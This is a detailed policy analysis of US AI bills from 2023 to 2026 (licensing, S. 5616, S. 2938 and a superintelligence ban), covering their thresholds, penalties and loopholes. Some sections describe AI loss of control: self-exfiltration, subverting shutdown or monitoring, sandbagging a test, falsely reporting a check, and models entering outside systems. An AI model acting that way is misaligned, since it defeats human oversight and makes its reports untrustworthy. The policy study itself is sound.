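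People who support open-weight models can accept that some models are dangerous and still object to licensing them. Anyone can inspect and adapt an open model, which helps independent researchers and small companies. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor everyone who uses a copy, so it might be unable to meet a licensing condition such as incident reporting. Such conditions could end the open release of capable models even if no regulator decided to ban it.

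This worry was realistic under the 2023 framework, whose only example of a sophisticated general-purpose model was GPT-4. By one estimate, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice as much computing to train as GPT-4. If GPT-4 had been the threshold, Meta would probably have needed a license.

Supporters of licensing can reply that checking a model before release matters most when the release is open, because nobody can recall the copies. They could also write different conditions for open models, with stricter testing before release and no duty to monitor users afterward. This answer is good if licensing covers only a few very capable models, but it becomes much weaker as models like GPT-4 become ordinary and the requirement applies to developers whose models pose no unusual danger.

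The lack of reliable tests is a more serious problem because it undermines the claim that a regulator can identify dangerous models. A test can show that a model gives useful help with a weapon. But if the model does not help, the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or someone may find a way around its safeguards a month later. A license might then give the public false confidence in a model that the regulator did not understand.

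The framework partly answers this objection because its conditions mainly concern a company's procedures. A regulator can check whether a developer tests its models and reports incidents, even if it cannot prove that a model is safe. The risk is that companies would do the paperwork well and still produce unsafe models. It would be better for the regulator to refuse a license when tests revealed a serious danger, without certifying that every licensed model was safe. S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 would have helped by improving the tests, so a member of Congress could consistently have supported a testing institute first and licensing later. But the delay would be harmful if dangerous models arrived before the tests were ready.

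A license might restrain the wrong companies even if the tests were good. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors, can wait a long time for approval, and can influence the people who write the rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended a licensing agency to the same Senate subcommittee in May 2023, which made some critics suspect that established companies wanted protection from competitors. A developer in another country might also ignore the license.

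The strength of this objection depends on which companies would need a license. At the rental price and chip utilization used earlier, a training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $28 million in computing alone. A company that can pay for that can probably pay for a safety program too. If the requirement also covered companies that make small changes to someone else's model, the burden would be much heavier in proportion to their costs. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address the risk of regulatory capture, though they would not stop companies from lobbying Congress. Its export controls would make it harder for some foreign developers to obtain advanced chips and models but would not require them to hold a license.

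*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 U.S. experts answered three rounds of questions from RAND in January and February 2025. Of 11 kinds of measure for reducing the chance of a catastrophe, the experts were most positive about voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may act the least promising. A license would probably combine all three.

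This is weak evidence that licensing would fail if Congress enacted it. The panel was small and judged measures partly on feasibility, at a time when the experts saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years. An expert who thought licensing would work but had no chance of passing would have had reason to rate it poorly. The panel preferred voluntary measures, but the developer most likely to release a dangerous model may be the least willing to volunteer it for testing.

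## Extreme risk as weapons and cyberattack: the Romney bill of 2024

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King also wanted to license the most powerful AI models, but for a narrower purpose than Blumenthal and Hawley. They worried that someone would use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack. They published a framework on this danger in April 2024. The bill they introduced in December, joined by Senator Hassan, replaced the license with a government review that officials could choose not to conduct.

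### The April 2024 framework

The four senators set out their proposal in a letter to Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, who were then preparing their AI roadmap. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator Angus King's office, includes the full letter. The senators acknowledge that AI could worsen disinformation, fraud, bias and threats to privacy, but leave those problems to other proposals. They ask Congress to guard against "four extreme risks", the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

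The letter's evidence is mostly official warnings and early experiments. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had testified that a small group with powerful enough AI could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. In one study, testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of this information online. They feared that AI would collect it in one place and make it usable by people with no expertise.

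Under the framework, which AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would then need a license to release it, which could allow open release of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators offered four options for the oversight body: an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

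*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, invited comments until May 17. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, replied on the last day. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but wanted it to cover systems that cause harm even when their users mean well. MIRI recommended testing for such harm during training as well as before release, and having outsiders audit developers. The bill adopted none of these recommendations.

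### From a license to a review

The senators changed a good deal between April and December.

| | April framework | December bill (S. 5616) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No separate notice |
| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer tests its own model and notifies the government, which may review it |
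| If the government does nothing | No release | Release can go ahead |
| Limited release | Tiers of license | No tiers |
| Overseer | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |

The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Its head, an under secretary with national security experience, would need Senate confirmation. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each lend the office at least one employee. The under secretary could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would help the office compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorized $50 million, which Congress would have had to appropriate separately.

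The office would have had a year from enactment to design an evaluation, which the sponsors called a "take-home test" because developers would run it themselves. The U.S. Senate's text then sets out these steps:

1. The developer evaluates its model, sends the office the results and gives written notice that it wants to release the model.
2. The under secretary decides whether to review the model.
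3. If there is a review, the office has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. Officials grade the developer's results against a standard rubric and can demand more material.
4. If they find "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit the release. The developer must hear of the decision within five days of the end of the review, and the office must explain it.
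5. The developer can ask for another review, which the office must finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide.

A developer that lost both reviews and then appealed could wait 280 days, even if it filed each request immediately. It could wait longer, because the first 90 days start only when the office accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for acceptance.

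According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The bill does not contain that phrase, and it creates a presumption only in the sense that a model can go on sale unless the government acts to stop it.

The bill may even allow a release during the review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, but the bill sets a deadline for the office and does not require the developer to wait. It forbids release only if the under secretary has already prohibited the model. A company could therefore notify the office on Monday and publish the model's weights on Tuesday. The office could have closed this gap in its regulations, but an explicit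 waiting requirement in the bill would have been safer.

The penalties have a similar problem. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. But the under secretary could prohibit a model only after a review, and a first review could begin only after the developer gave notice. A company that never gave notice would break the law but risk only a fine of up to $1 million a day, not prison. That is at most $365 million for a year, which a large developer might be willing to pay for a very profitable model. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the notice requirement, so the company probably could not evade it for long.

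The bill also has no procedure for reopening a case. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards a month after the review ended, the office would have no clear power to order the model's withdrawal.

### Duties on developers, chip sellers and cloud companies

Some of the bill's duties would apply well before a model was ready for release. Developers would have to follow federal standards for red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and report how they did so. They would also have to meet cybersecurity standards to protect their models' weights. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write or choose those standards, but the bill gives it no deadline. The developers' reports might have alerted the office to a model still in training, and so partly replaced the notice that the framework required.

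Owners of the largest data centers would have to report only their names and the facilities' locations, not who was training a model there.

Banks already have to verify who their customers are, and the bill would set similar know-your-customer rules for companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing over the internet. These companies would have to record each foreign customer's name, real owners, internet address if relevant, and where it would use the product. They would also have to report customers who might endanger national security.

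Foreign customers could avoid these checks easily. The bill treats any entity organized under American law as a United States person, so a foreign company could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and buy through it. The seller would not have to ask who owned the subsidiary, because the required standards cover only transactions with foreign persons. For the same reason, the rules would not apply to purchases by an American terrorist. Requiring ownership information for every very large purchase would have dealt with both problems, though it would have taken some privacy from ordinary business customers.

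### Baseline risk

The bill compares what people can do with a model to what they can do without it. A chemistry textbook might also help someone make a poison, but that isn't a good enough reason to ban it. The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The evaluation must assess whether the model raises the risk above that level.

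Suppose the office recruits volunteers and gives them a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a pathogen. Some of them can use the new model and others cannot. The results, out of 100 volunteers in each group, might look like this:

| Volunteers | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Novices who also have a smaller AI model | 10 | 12 | 2 |
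| Trained biologists | 60 | 64 | 4 |

The model triples the success rate of novices who otherwise have only the internet, but barely helps those who already have a smaller AI model. The bill's wording favors the second comparison, because only models above the 10^26 threshold count as covered and a smaller model is therefore part of the baseline. As small models improved, the baseline would rise and each new frontier model would seem to add less danger, even if more novices were succeeding. This makes some sense, because banning the new model would prevent few attacks if a smaller one was almost as useful. But the bill gives the office no power over the smaller models that raised the baseline.

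A competitor's covered model does not count toward the baseline. If one company had already released a model that helped 12 novices in 100, a second company could not defend an equally dangerous model by arguing that the harm was already done.

The bill also does not specify whose ability to measure. It refers only to "a person", who could be a novice or a biologist. The senators' letter was mainly about non-experts, which suggests testing novices. However, a small improvement among experts could be more dangerous, because so many of them nearly succeed already.

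The bill also does not define how large an increase is too large. With 100 volunteers in each group, an observed increase of 8 percentage points is consistent with a true increase of about 1 to 15. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss an increase from 1 success in 10,000 to 3, which could matter if millions of people used the model. The office would have had to settle such questions in its rubric.

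The result also depends on the model's safeguards. If the model refused most dangerous requests, perhaps only 5 novices in 100 would succeed with it, an increase of 1 point. That is a fair measure for a chatbot on the company's own servers. But MIRI warned that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training quickly and cheaply, and recommended treating an open-weight model as though it had no safety training. For such a model, the relevant figure is 12 in 100. The bill requires an evaluation that can take account of model weights, but it does not require testing with the safeguards removed.

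### What counts as extreme

The bill never defines "extreme risk". The term appears in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" clause, and Senator Maggie Hassan's office explained it in a press release as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. This classifies risks by the type of weapon, regardless of the amount of damage. Helping an amateur break into a few email accounts creates a cyber risk, but it would hardly threaten national security, and the under secretary would have to find a national security risk before banning a model. Under this classification, an AI system that took control of the economy without using any of these weapons would not pose an extreme risk.

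The bill explicitly bars the under secretary from requiring developers to use the evaluation to test for "risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks". A separate clause limits the red-teaming standards in the same way. The definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only those related to the listed risks.

If a model in training copied itself to an outside server without anyone's instruction, the bill's review would not apply, because the developer would not yet have tried to release the model. The cybersecurity standards might incidentally help, since MIRI expected measures against theft to make this kind of escape harder at first. An evaluation of the model's hacking skills might also show that it could escape, but not whether it was inclined to, because the evaluation tests what people can do with the model's help.

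The bill could otherwise cover loss of control only in the office's studies of "unforeseen challenges and new risks". The first study would be due within three years of enactment, and later ones at least every two years. If the bill had become law on the day the senators introduced it, the first study could have arrived as late as December 2027. The under secretary could use a study to warn Congress that developers were losing control of their systems, but could not ban a model for that reason.

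Leaving out loss of control helped the sponsors in several ways. The bill could draw on federal agencies' existing experts in nuclear materials, disease and computer security. Misuse is also easier to test for. As MIRI acknowledged, experts can name the most dangerous actions in advance and check whether a person can carry them out with the model's help, whereas testing for autonomy requires finding everything the model can do. A short list of weapons also reassured companies that the office would not start policing political bias or job losses. And an appeal to national security suited a bill sponsored by two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent.

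Even so, the sponsors could have included loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic already had policies on dangerous model autonomy in 2023, which MIRI cited in its comments. In 2025, California's SB 53 put loss of control beside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also lists it among the risks a federal law should address. But SB 53 requires less of the government, because companies must publish how they assess these risks and officials don't have to approve each model. A ban backed by prison terms needs a clearer test, and in 2024 nobody had a good one for loss of control. The sponsors could have required developers to test for it and report the results, and reserved the ban for weapons and cyberattacks.

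### Reactions to the bill

Advocates of AI regulation liked the bill, and some described it as broader than it was. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* announced the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and presented the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". The group's president, Brad Carson, called it the first comprehensive legislation on AI's existential risks. The words "existential", "extinction" and "misalignment" do not appear in the bill. "Existential" is defensible, because an engineered pandemic could in principle cause human extinction, but "misalignment" is wrong, because the office would not have tested whether systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

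Romney's language became narrower over the year. In April he spoke of risks to "national security and our humanity at large". In June he told a reporter that no federal rule yet restricted actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). His December statement repeated most of the April sentence but mentioned only national security.

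The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) said the bill would provide a lot of security "at little or no cost to innovation". Five months later, the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained in a fundraising post that the bill made no provision for misaligned AI or for AI that upsets the global balance of power. The two assessments are compatible, since a bill can protect well against weapons and ignore other risks. But someone who read only the December announcements could easily have missed how much the bill left out.

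Many of the objections date from before the bill and concern the framework or licensing in general. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese of New York University said that it would be hard to define which AI the framework covered, that the Commerce Department lacked the authority to oversee it, and that a new agency would add a layer of bureaucracy for the military and intelligence services. The bill addressed the first two objections with a compute threshold and new legal powers for Commerce, but did much less about the third. Unlike S. 3312, it has no exemption for defense systems, so a company supplying a covered model to the Pentagon might have had to go through the same process.

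IBM opposed licensing and federal oversight of advanced models. Its vice president for government affairs, Chris Padilla, told Roll Call that the government should instead hold developers and users liable in court for harm. He also argued that many developers examining an open model could find dangers better than one company examining its own. Open scrutiny works well for ordinary software, where users can install a corrected version, but less well against a terrorist, who would keep the old one. Courts impose liability after the harm, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security warned that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly make regulation too late.

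The free-market magazine Reason (2023) had objected to earlier proposals over regulatory capture, and had also argued that an AI regulator could interfere in nearly every part of the economy because AI has so many uses. The Romney bill's list of risks answers the second objection well, since the office could not have used its evaluation to regulate hiring software or medical advice. It does less about capture, because large developers would still have had more influence than anyone else over the design of the test.

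Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told PYMNTS that other countries would press ahead while the United States restricted itself. A 90-day review could make a company lose its lead over a rival. Green-Lowe answered the same objection to his center's own model bill by arguing that cybersecurity and know-your-customer rules would slow China more than audits would slow American companies, because so much Chinese progress came from following American work. The Romney bill contains both kinds of rule, so his argument applies to it too, but the argument depends on effective rules, and the bill's customer checks are easy to avoid.

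### After the bill died

S. 5616 expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and Romney retired from the Senate the same month. His four cosponsors stayed, but there is no sign that any of them reintroduced the bill that year.

They would have faced a less welcoming Senate. The bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, whose new chairman, Ted Cruz, announced a hearing in May 2025 on how to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain", according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). By the end of the year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the bill relied on to advise developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports. But Republican opposition was not necessarily firm. The forum post *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* describes Republican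 staff in 2025 as open to reducing catastrophic risk but waiting for the Trump administration to take a position.

The administration later became interested in reviewing models itself. The Civitas Institute noted press reports that the President's team was considering reviews before release, and that Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, had suggested a process like the Food and Drug Administration's. By August 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models using criteria it had not specified. Under Romney's bill, a company whose model was blocked would have known which risks the government could consider and how long the government had to decide, and would have had a right to an explanation and an appeal.

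## Superintelligence and loss of control: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

The Romney bill barred its review office from making developers test for anything except weapons and cyber threats. Nine months later, on September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which gives loss of control a central place. None of the main earlier proposals had defined superintelligence, loss of control or scheming. S. 2938 is weaker than Romney's bill in one respect, because the government could examine any model above the compute threshold but could not stop a developer from releasing one that turned out to be dangerous.

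### Three conditions for superintelligence

The U.S. Senate's text defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of these characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

1. It can run a device or software "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time", in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision making, learning and adaptive behavior.
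3. It could potentially change its own functions without human help, and the changes "could plausibly circumvent" people's control of it, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The first condition excludes a system that answers hard questions but waits for a person after each answer. The second excludes specialized systems, though it leaves open whether "human" performance means that of an average person or an expert, which makes a large difference in medicine or law. The third excludes any system that cannot change itself.

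Suppose an AI mathematician could prove theorems beyond any human's ability and work alone for weeks, but could not alter its own code or weights. It may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because mathematics is only one domain, and the third because it cannot modify itself. Few people would object to that result. But if its developer extended its abilities until it also outperformed people at engineering, persuasion and computer hacking, it would still not be a superintelligence under the bill. The definition is too narrow here, because such a system could break into computers and manipulate people without modifying itself.

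The system might still qualify because of the word "easily". If an engineer could connect it to its own training software in an afternoon, it could easily be modified to meet the third condition. But the bill doesn't specify for whom the change must be easy. A change that is easy for a company with a large data center may be impossible for a thief with a copy of the weights. An official could cite "easily", "potentially" and "plausibly" to classify a system as a superintelligence, and its developer could cite "all" to dispute that.

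What counts as self-modification is also unclear. An AI agent that saves notes and consults them later has changed its future behavior, but this hardly threatens human control. A system that designs a separate, more capable successor has arguably not modified "its own functions", although I. J. Good described this very process in 1965. Hawley and Blumenthal had that danger in mind, since they list "automated AI development capabilities" among the subjects of the Energy Department's report to Congress, and they could have added it to the definition in a few words.

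The final phrase, about risks to humanity, makes the definition depend partly on whether a system is dangerous. A developer that could show its system was safe could argue that it had not built a superintelligence, however capable the system was. Yet one of the main purposes of the testing program is to find out whether such a system is safe.

### Loss of control, scheming and adverse incidents

A "loss-of-control scenario" under the bill is any one of seven kinds of behavior. An AI system might:

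- act contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviate from rules set by its designers or operators;
- alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operate beyond its intended scope;
- pursue goals its designers or operators did not intend;
- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. If an airline tells its customer service chatbot to answer in plain text and the chatbot produces a bulleted list, it has acted contrary to an operator's instruction, which the bill's wording makes a loss-of-control scenario. A court might take the word "otherwise" to mean that the first six items also cover only harmful behavior. But that reading would exclude some of the cases the sponsors cared about most, because subverting a shutdown mechanism is worrying even when it does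 no harm.

No company would pay a fine because its chatbot used bullet points. The problem is what such a wide definition does to the test results, because the program must collect data on how likely each model is to cause an adverse incident. Suppose a chatbot breaks a formatting rule once in 200 replies and tries to disable its monitoring software once in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 replies, the chances of seeing each behavior at least once are:

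formatting lapse: 1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3 percent

attempt to disable monitoring: 1 − 0.99999^1000 ≈ 1 percent

This chatbot would get almost the same combined score for loss of control as one that never interfered with its monitoring. The Department of Energy could solve this by reporting each kind of behavior separately and grading it by severity, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

The narrower term "scheming behavior" means behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. A model that deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills would meet this definition, but one that lied to a customer would meet it only if the customer counted as an operator, a term the bill leaves undefined. The definition is harder to apply to a coding assistant that reports running a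 safety check it never ran. If the report is a plain error, "deceive" seems the wrong word, but the bill has no test for telling error from deception, and researchers often struggle to do so.

Both terms fall under a broader one, "adverse AI incident", which also covers the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will weaponize an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and failed attempts at any of these. Including attempts is sensible because a failed attempt to evade shutdown still reveals something important about a model.

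The definition also covers harms far removed from loss of control, including a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Because of the "and", an incident might have to damage all three, though the sponsors presumably meant any one. An AI system can cause this kind of harm while working exactly as its owner wants. Laboratory tests are a poor way to predict it, because the effect on jobs depends on prices, hiring and how many firms buy the software.

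| Hypothetical case | Superintelligence? | Loss of control? | Scheming? | Adverse incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot breaks its operator's formatting rule | No | Yes, on the wording | No | Yes, on the wording |
| Obedient superhuman mathematician that cannot modify itself | No | No | No | No |
| Obedient system that beats people at nearly everything but cannot modify itself | No, unless someone could easily add the ability | No | No | No |
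| Model deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills | Not for this reason | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting system works as intended and puts most accountants out of work | No | No | No | Unclear |

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarizes the 2026 incidents in which models under test entered real outside systems. These incidents easily fit the loss-of-control definition, because the models went beyond the scope their operators intended. They would count as scheming only where a model also deceived its operators.

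### Taking part without having to pass

The Department of Energy would run the testing program. It oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experience with classified research and very large computers. The program would work as follows:

1. The department sets up the program within 90 days of enactment.
2. Every developer of a covered model takes part and hands over code, training data, weights and other details when the department requests them.
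3. Testers try to get the model past its safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, outside assessors also examine models, sometimes without knowing which model they have.
4. The department gives the developer a formal report on the risks and recommends ways to contain them.
5. Within 360 days of enactment, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it updates at least once a year.
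6. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

No one decides at any stage whether the model may go on sale. If testers found that a new model tried to switch off its monitoring software in one trial out of 50, its developer could read the report, disagree with it and legally release the model the same afternoon, provided the developer had taken part in the program and supplied everything the department requested. A competitor that refused to hand over the training data could not release its model, even if the model behaved perfectly.

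The developer might not even have to wait for the report before release, because the bill sets no deadline for a test and does not require one to finish first. The Secretary of Energy could argue that "participate" implies waiting for the results, but the bill doesn't define the word or give the Secretary a general power to write rules. An explicit waiting period would have settled the question, both here and in Romney's bill.

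The duty to take part in the program applies to anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could request information about a model long before its release. The ban on deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore let its own staff use an untested model, as long as it cooperated with the program.

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum, whereas $1 million a day was the maximum in Romney's proposal. A large developer might survive a year of fines at the minimum rate, but a ten-person company that substantially modified a very large open model could go bankrupt within a week. The bill doesn't specify who would set the amount above the minimum, or whether a company could avoid the fine by showing that it had misunderstood the law in good faith.

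The program's start and end dates cause another problem. The ban on deployment has no starting date of its own, so it would apply on the day of enactment. The program might take 90 days to create, and developers could not join it until then. Because "deploy" includes providing access, the ban might also affect models already on sale. The same problem would recur seven years later if the program ended but the requirement to participate remained. A judge would probably excuse developers from joining a program that did not exist, but it would have been better to tie the ban to the program's dates.

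If Congress had enacted the bill on the day it was introduced, the program would have begun by December 28, 2025, and the first plan would have been due on September 24, 2026, after about nine months of test results. The plan would have had to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, propose continuous monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing, and advise whether a new agency or more money was needed. Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed licenses in their 2023 framework, but this bill would have required the department to gather evidence before Congress decided.

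### Nationalization as an option

The program must also prepare options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization would mean the government taking ownership of an AI company or its systems. The bill would only require officials to consider this option, and Congress would have to pass another law to authorize it.

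That law would probably be necessary. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a leading AI company could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

People who fear a race between companies have a reason to want the option of nationalization, because a single public owner could stop competing projects, guard the weights as a military secret and slow down without losing customers to a rival. It would also keep a private company from holding more power than the government meant to regulate it. However, public ownership does not make a system easier to control, and officials who believed they were racing China might move as quickly as any company. Nationalization could also give a president sole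 control of an extremely powerful system, which would worry anyone concerned about the civil liberties that S. 2938 lists.

Studying these questions in advance is reasonable, since a plan written during an emergency would probably be worse. But the bill's wording leaves unclear when the department must write the options. They are for use "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise", so a reluctant department might conclude that it can wait until then. The separate plan for Congress reduces this risk, because it is due within 360 days regardless and must include options for dangers that the tests show to be imminent.

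### Reasons and objections

In the bill's opening clauses, the sponsors argue that AI is advancing toward human-level ability in almost every domain and that Congress needs empirical data before it decides how to regulate. Companies hold most of that data, so S. 2938, unlike S. 4178, makes participation compulsory. It postpones the decision about what to forbid, so a member of Congress who was unsure whether superintelligence was possible could still support it.

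One objection is that postponing the decision leaves the public exposed. If the testers discovered a serious danger in the program's first month, the Secretary could only warn the developer and Congress. The bill doesn't require the department to publish its results, so customers might never hear of the warning. Supporters could answer that ignoring a formal report would weaken a developer's defense in a later lawsuit over the harm. That might deter some companies, but the plaintiff would first have to obtain the report, and much of the testing would be classified. The sponsors could have let the Secretary delay a release for a few months after a severe finding to give Congress some time to respond.

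Collecting the weights itself creates a risk of theft. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the department kept copies from every leading developer, a spy who got into one building could steal them all. The department is used to guarding secrets of this value, and it could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' premises, since the bill requires developers to hand over only what the department requests. But the bill sets no security standard for the weights, includes no rule on trade secrets, and authorizes no money for either.

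The tests also might not prove much. If 3,000 trials of a model produced no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model that performed a million tasks a day might cause 1,000 incidents daily. Access to the weights would help with a model that behaves well only during tests, since researchers could study its internal workings as well as its answers.

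The U.S. Senate had not moved S. 2938 beyond the Commerce Committee by June 2026.

### The ban bill of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, used some of the same wording for a much more drastic purpose in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that both were in committee that November.

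In their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar kept the phrases "can easily be modified to exhibit" and "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" from S. 2938. They had changed the wording by the time they introduced the bill, as Stan (2026) describes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| | S. 2938, September 2025 | Summary, September 3, 2026 | Ban bill, September 23, 2026 |
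|---|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Long autonomous operation | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Self-modification | Required | Not required | Not required, but a warning sign |
| Other way to qualify | None | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

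S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, defines superintelligence by three conditions that must all be met, while the Sanders–Casar ban bill requires only one of two. An obedient system that outperforms people at nearly everything but cannot modify itself would not count as superintelligence under S. 2938, but the ban bill would make it illegal. A system that is superhuman only at mathematics would remain legal under both bills, unless it could also plan and carry out humanity's downfall. The ban bill's second condition covers permanent disempowerment without extinction, which the 2022 Act's definition of existential risk leaves out.

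The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" mattered because people could go to prison for building a superintelligence. The September 3 wording would have covered a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor might have applied it to models already on sale. The later wording covers fewer systems, but a developer still cannot know exactly what a training run will produce. A stricter definition would not solve this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A criminal law using that definition would permit a system that surpassed people at everything except one trivial task.

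Sanders and Casar therefore also proposed to act before a system reaches superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. Whether the bill bans a characteristic or treats it as a warning sign matters a great deal for deception. S. 2938 defines scheming as something a system does, but the capacity to deceive is much more common. Nearly any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has it, so an outright ban on that capacity would cover most language models. Casar's main target was narrower. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders,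 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told reporters that the bill aims at "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Stan reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, so a dispute over appointments could prolong it for years. An administration eager to resume development would have a strong reason to staff the department quickly, perhaps with officials likely to approve whatever companies submitted.

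After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The charter restores the license requirement that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 but left out of S. 2938. Cooperating with testing would no longer be enough to let a company release a model that raised concerns among testers.

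The 2026 bill also carries far heavier penalties than S. 2938. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. That penalty, MeriTalk explains, would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas S. 2938 treats a superintelligence as something the government might manage or even own.

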